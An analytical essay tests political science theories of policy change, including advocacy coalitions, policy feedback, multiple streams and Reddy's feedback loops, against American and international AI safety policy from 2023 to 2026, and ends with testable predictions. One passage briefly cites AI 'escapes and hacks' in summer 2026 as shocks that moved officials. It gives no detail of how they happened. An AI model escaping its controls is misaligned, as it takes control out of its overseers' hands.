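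Light regulation of technology companies makes more sense as the equilibrium, with 2023 as a brief disturbance and 2025 as mostly a return to normal. This would explain why Biden asked so little of companies and why senators added no safety duties in their 2024 roadmap. Baumgartner and colleagues also expect reformers who fail in one venue to try another, which fits the passage of frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois while Congress passed none.

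The theory explains 2026 less well, when the press, the public and Congress were all alarmed, as they had been about crime. Baumgartner and colleagues warn that an issue can reach the agenda without leading to major change, because opponents often weaken reforms at the decision stage. The warning is sensible, but it means that neither a new law nor the lack of one would refute the theory in the short run. The theory is easier to test on budgets, where researchers can look for long runs of small changes with a few huge ones among them. The AI safety institutes have existed for only about three years, which is too short for such a test.

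### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework for disputes that combine conflicting goals, technical disagreement and several levels of government. AI safety has all three. In a 2007 chapter in *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier and Christopher Weible sort the beliefs of people involved in policy into three levels. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

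| Level of belief | What it covers | Example from AI | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Human nature, basic values, government versus markets | Whether the state should restrain business at all | Hardly ever after childhood |
| Policy core | How serious a problem is, what causes it, who should decide | Whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe | Rarely, and seldom because of evidence |
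| Secondary | Details of particular rules and budgets | Whether a review should last 30 or 90 days | Through evidence and bargaining |

People who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their work form a coalition. They tend to overestimate their opponents' power and malice, which Sabatier calls the "devil shift", and this makes them even less willing to learn from the other side. A major change of policy therefore needs a shock, such as an election, a recession or a disaster. The shock can shift money, public support and above all legal authority between coalitions, and a minority coalition may then take over without having persuaded anyone.

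This describes January 2025 well. The election had given legal authority to people who had always opposed Biden's AI safety requirements.

The advocacy coalition framework also fits 2026 surprisingly well. The escapes and hacks of that summer were shocks from within the field, which Sabatier and Weible had added to the theory. Officials shifted mainly on secondary questions, such as outside audits, while Trump and Scott Bessent still dismissed the warnings of existential risk.

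Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" is a clear example of the devil shift. Safety advocates may be prone to it too if they believe AI investors control elections, since those investors' candidates lost most of the close races. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that both sides of the fight over California's SB 1047 generally wanted innovation and safety, but disagreed about how likely and how imminent the risks were. Sabatier treats the seriousness of a problem as a policy core belief, so shared aims would not make this disagreement easy to resolve.

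The theory's main weakness here is that Sabatier, who introduced it in the 1988 article *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change*, meant it to cover periods of "a decade or more". Governments had been working on frontier AI for little over a year when Trump took office. Donors and researchers had campaigned on AI risk for longer, but their opponents mostly organised after 2023. Two or three years of evidence can show that beliefs didn't change quickly, but not that they are stable.

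Some of the most important people also changed position faster than the theory allows. Cédric O turned against regulation once he worked for Mistral, and Sam Altman moved away from binding rules and back towards caution within about three years. Sabatier cites research on offshore oil that found self-interest matters more to groups with an economic stake than to groups promoting a cause. Self-interest probably explains why both men changed position, but that gives beliefs a smaller role than the theory does.

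The coalitions also don't match the parties. In *Making AI policy*, an episode of a political science podcast (Grossmann), the researcher Heonuk Ha reports that Democrats in Congress were more active on AI than Republicans and more positive about promoting it. Jacobson and colleagues think early advocates took advantage of this confusion through "subsystem shopping", attaching an AI bill to whichever policy field makes it easiest to pass. An AI bill about insurance, for example, faces different opponents from one about policing. The tactic is harder to use for frontier models, because their dangers don't belong to any established policy field.

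### Why Biden's order had few defenders

Policies can also create the groups that later protect them, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. The usual example is Social Security, the American public pension. It gave older people an income to defend, and they became some of the country's most reliable voters.

Biden's reporting rule gave nobody as strong a reason to defend it as the companies had to oppose it. Suppose it cost five companies $1 million each and gave each of 340 million Americans ten cents' worth of added safety. The total benefit would be $34 million, nearly seven times the cost, but a company would have far more reason to complain to Congress over $1 million than any citizen would have to defend the rule over ten cents. The reports also went to the government, so the public never saw how it benefited. And because the rule rested on an executive order, Trump could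 end it without a vote.

The AI Safety Institute's staff and partner organisations had a stake in it, and it survived under new names, as Downs and Baumgartner et al. would both expect.

Passing a law helps protect a safety rule, but legislators can still repeal or delay it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites both the EU regulation that amended the AI Act and a law firm's guide to how Colorado repealed and replaced its AI statute. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties before they applied, so no job applicant or borrower had yet benefited from them and had a reason to object to the delay. To last, a safety rule probably needs people who benefit from it early. The White House accord of September 2026 might create such a group if firms that sell AI audits come to depend on the work.

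The policies that replaced Biden's have produced far more obvious beneficiaries. Chen (2026) argues in *The Big AI State* that deregulation is only part of Trump's AI policy and that his administration is also using industrial policy to seek global technological dominance. Data centres and chip orders bring large revenues to builders, suppliers and investors, who then have a reason to lobby for more.

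### A model of self-reinforcing loops

*Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) combines industrial policy and international rivalry in a single diagram. The diagram starts from "creative insecurity", Mark Taylor's term for a foreign threat that makes domestic rivals unite behind spending on science and technology. Reddy thinks this insecurity drives two self-reinforcing loops, while a third loop works against them.

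- In the Build Race, insecurity leads to industrial policy, which attracts investment and makes AI more capable. Rival countries do the same, so everyone feels less secure.
- In the Sinking Floor, insecure governments refuse binding commitments. Their agreements become weaker and less credible, and so give them little reassurance.
- In the Lagging Brake, visible harm leads the public to demand oversight, and regulation follows. But harm appears slowly, and the industry's lobbying grows with its investment.

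How much a self-reinforcing loop matters depends on its strength. If each trip round the loop returns a fraction g of the original push, the total effect is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

times the push, as long as g is less than 1. At 0.5 the loop doubles the effect of a shock, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, the effect keeps growing until something else stops it. Reddy, who used the AI model Claude to help brainstorm the diagram, gives no figures for any of the links. The model therefore can't distinguish a race that speeds policy up a little from one that nobody can stop.

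Some of the history behind Reddy's argument is also questionable. Reddy writes that "the two most capable states" walked away in Paris, but the two that refused to sign were the United States and Britain. China, the rival that supposedly drives American insecurity, did sign.

The loops explain why the turn lasted better than why it began, since the insecurity was about as strong under Biden. They also misidentify the obstacle to regulation in 2026. Reddy hoped that a focusing event such as Mythos could overcome the brake's delay, and to some extent it did, as the public demanded oversight within months. But the president did not want binding rules and stopped them, and the diagram does not include any individual with that power.

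### Which theory fits best

Multiple streams theory, in the version with separate windows for setting the agenda and for deciding, fits both years best. It explains why policy changed suddenly in 2025, when the person who could decide wanted it to, and only to a limited extent in 2026, when almost everything had shifted except his preferences. Advocacy coalition theory fits almost as well, and it better explains why those preferences didn't change despite the evidence. But it assumes that beliefs are stable, which a few years can't establish, and several leading figures changed theirs.

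Kingdon's framework is less convincing abroad. France changed its position on general-purpose models under the same president, and Australia dropped its planned guardrails after the same party won re-election. Neither country had a clear policy window created by political change. The structural power of business explains both cases more simply because it doesn't depend on such a window.

The theories disagree about what should happen next, so later events can test them.

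| Theory | What should bring binding federal rules | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | A president who wants them while the problem is prominent and a bill is ready | Strict rules with no change in who can decide or in what they want |
| Punctuated equilibrium | An image of AI as dangerous that replaces the race, in a venue its supporters can reach | Lasting strict rules while the race remains the accepted image |
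| Advocacy coalitions | A shift of legal authority to the safety coalition | Leading opponents changing their core beliefs because of evidence |
| Policy feedback | An organised group that gains from safety rules | Rules without such a group surviving a hostile government |
| Reddy's loops | Visible harm and better monitoring | Rivalry easing while governments still refuse any rules |

The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 will only partly test multiple streams theory, because they will control which bills reach a vote but Trump will keep his veto. The theory therefore implies that there will be many more proposals and hearings, but that binding rules will pass mainly where Democrats can attach them to legislation he needs, such as the annual defence bill.
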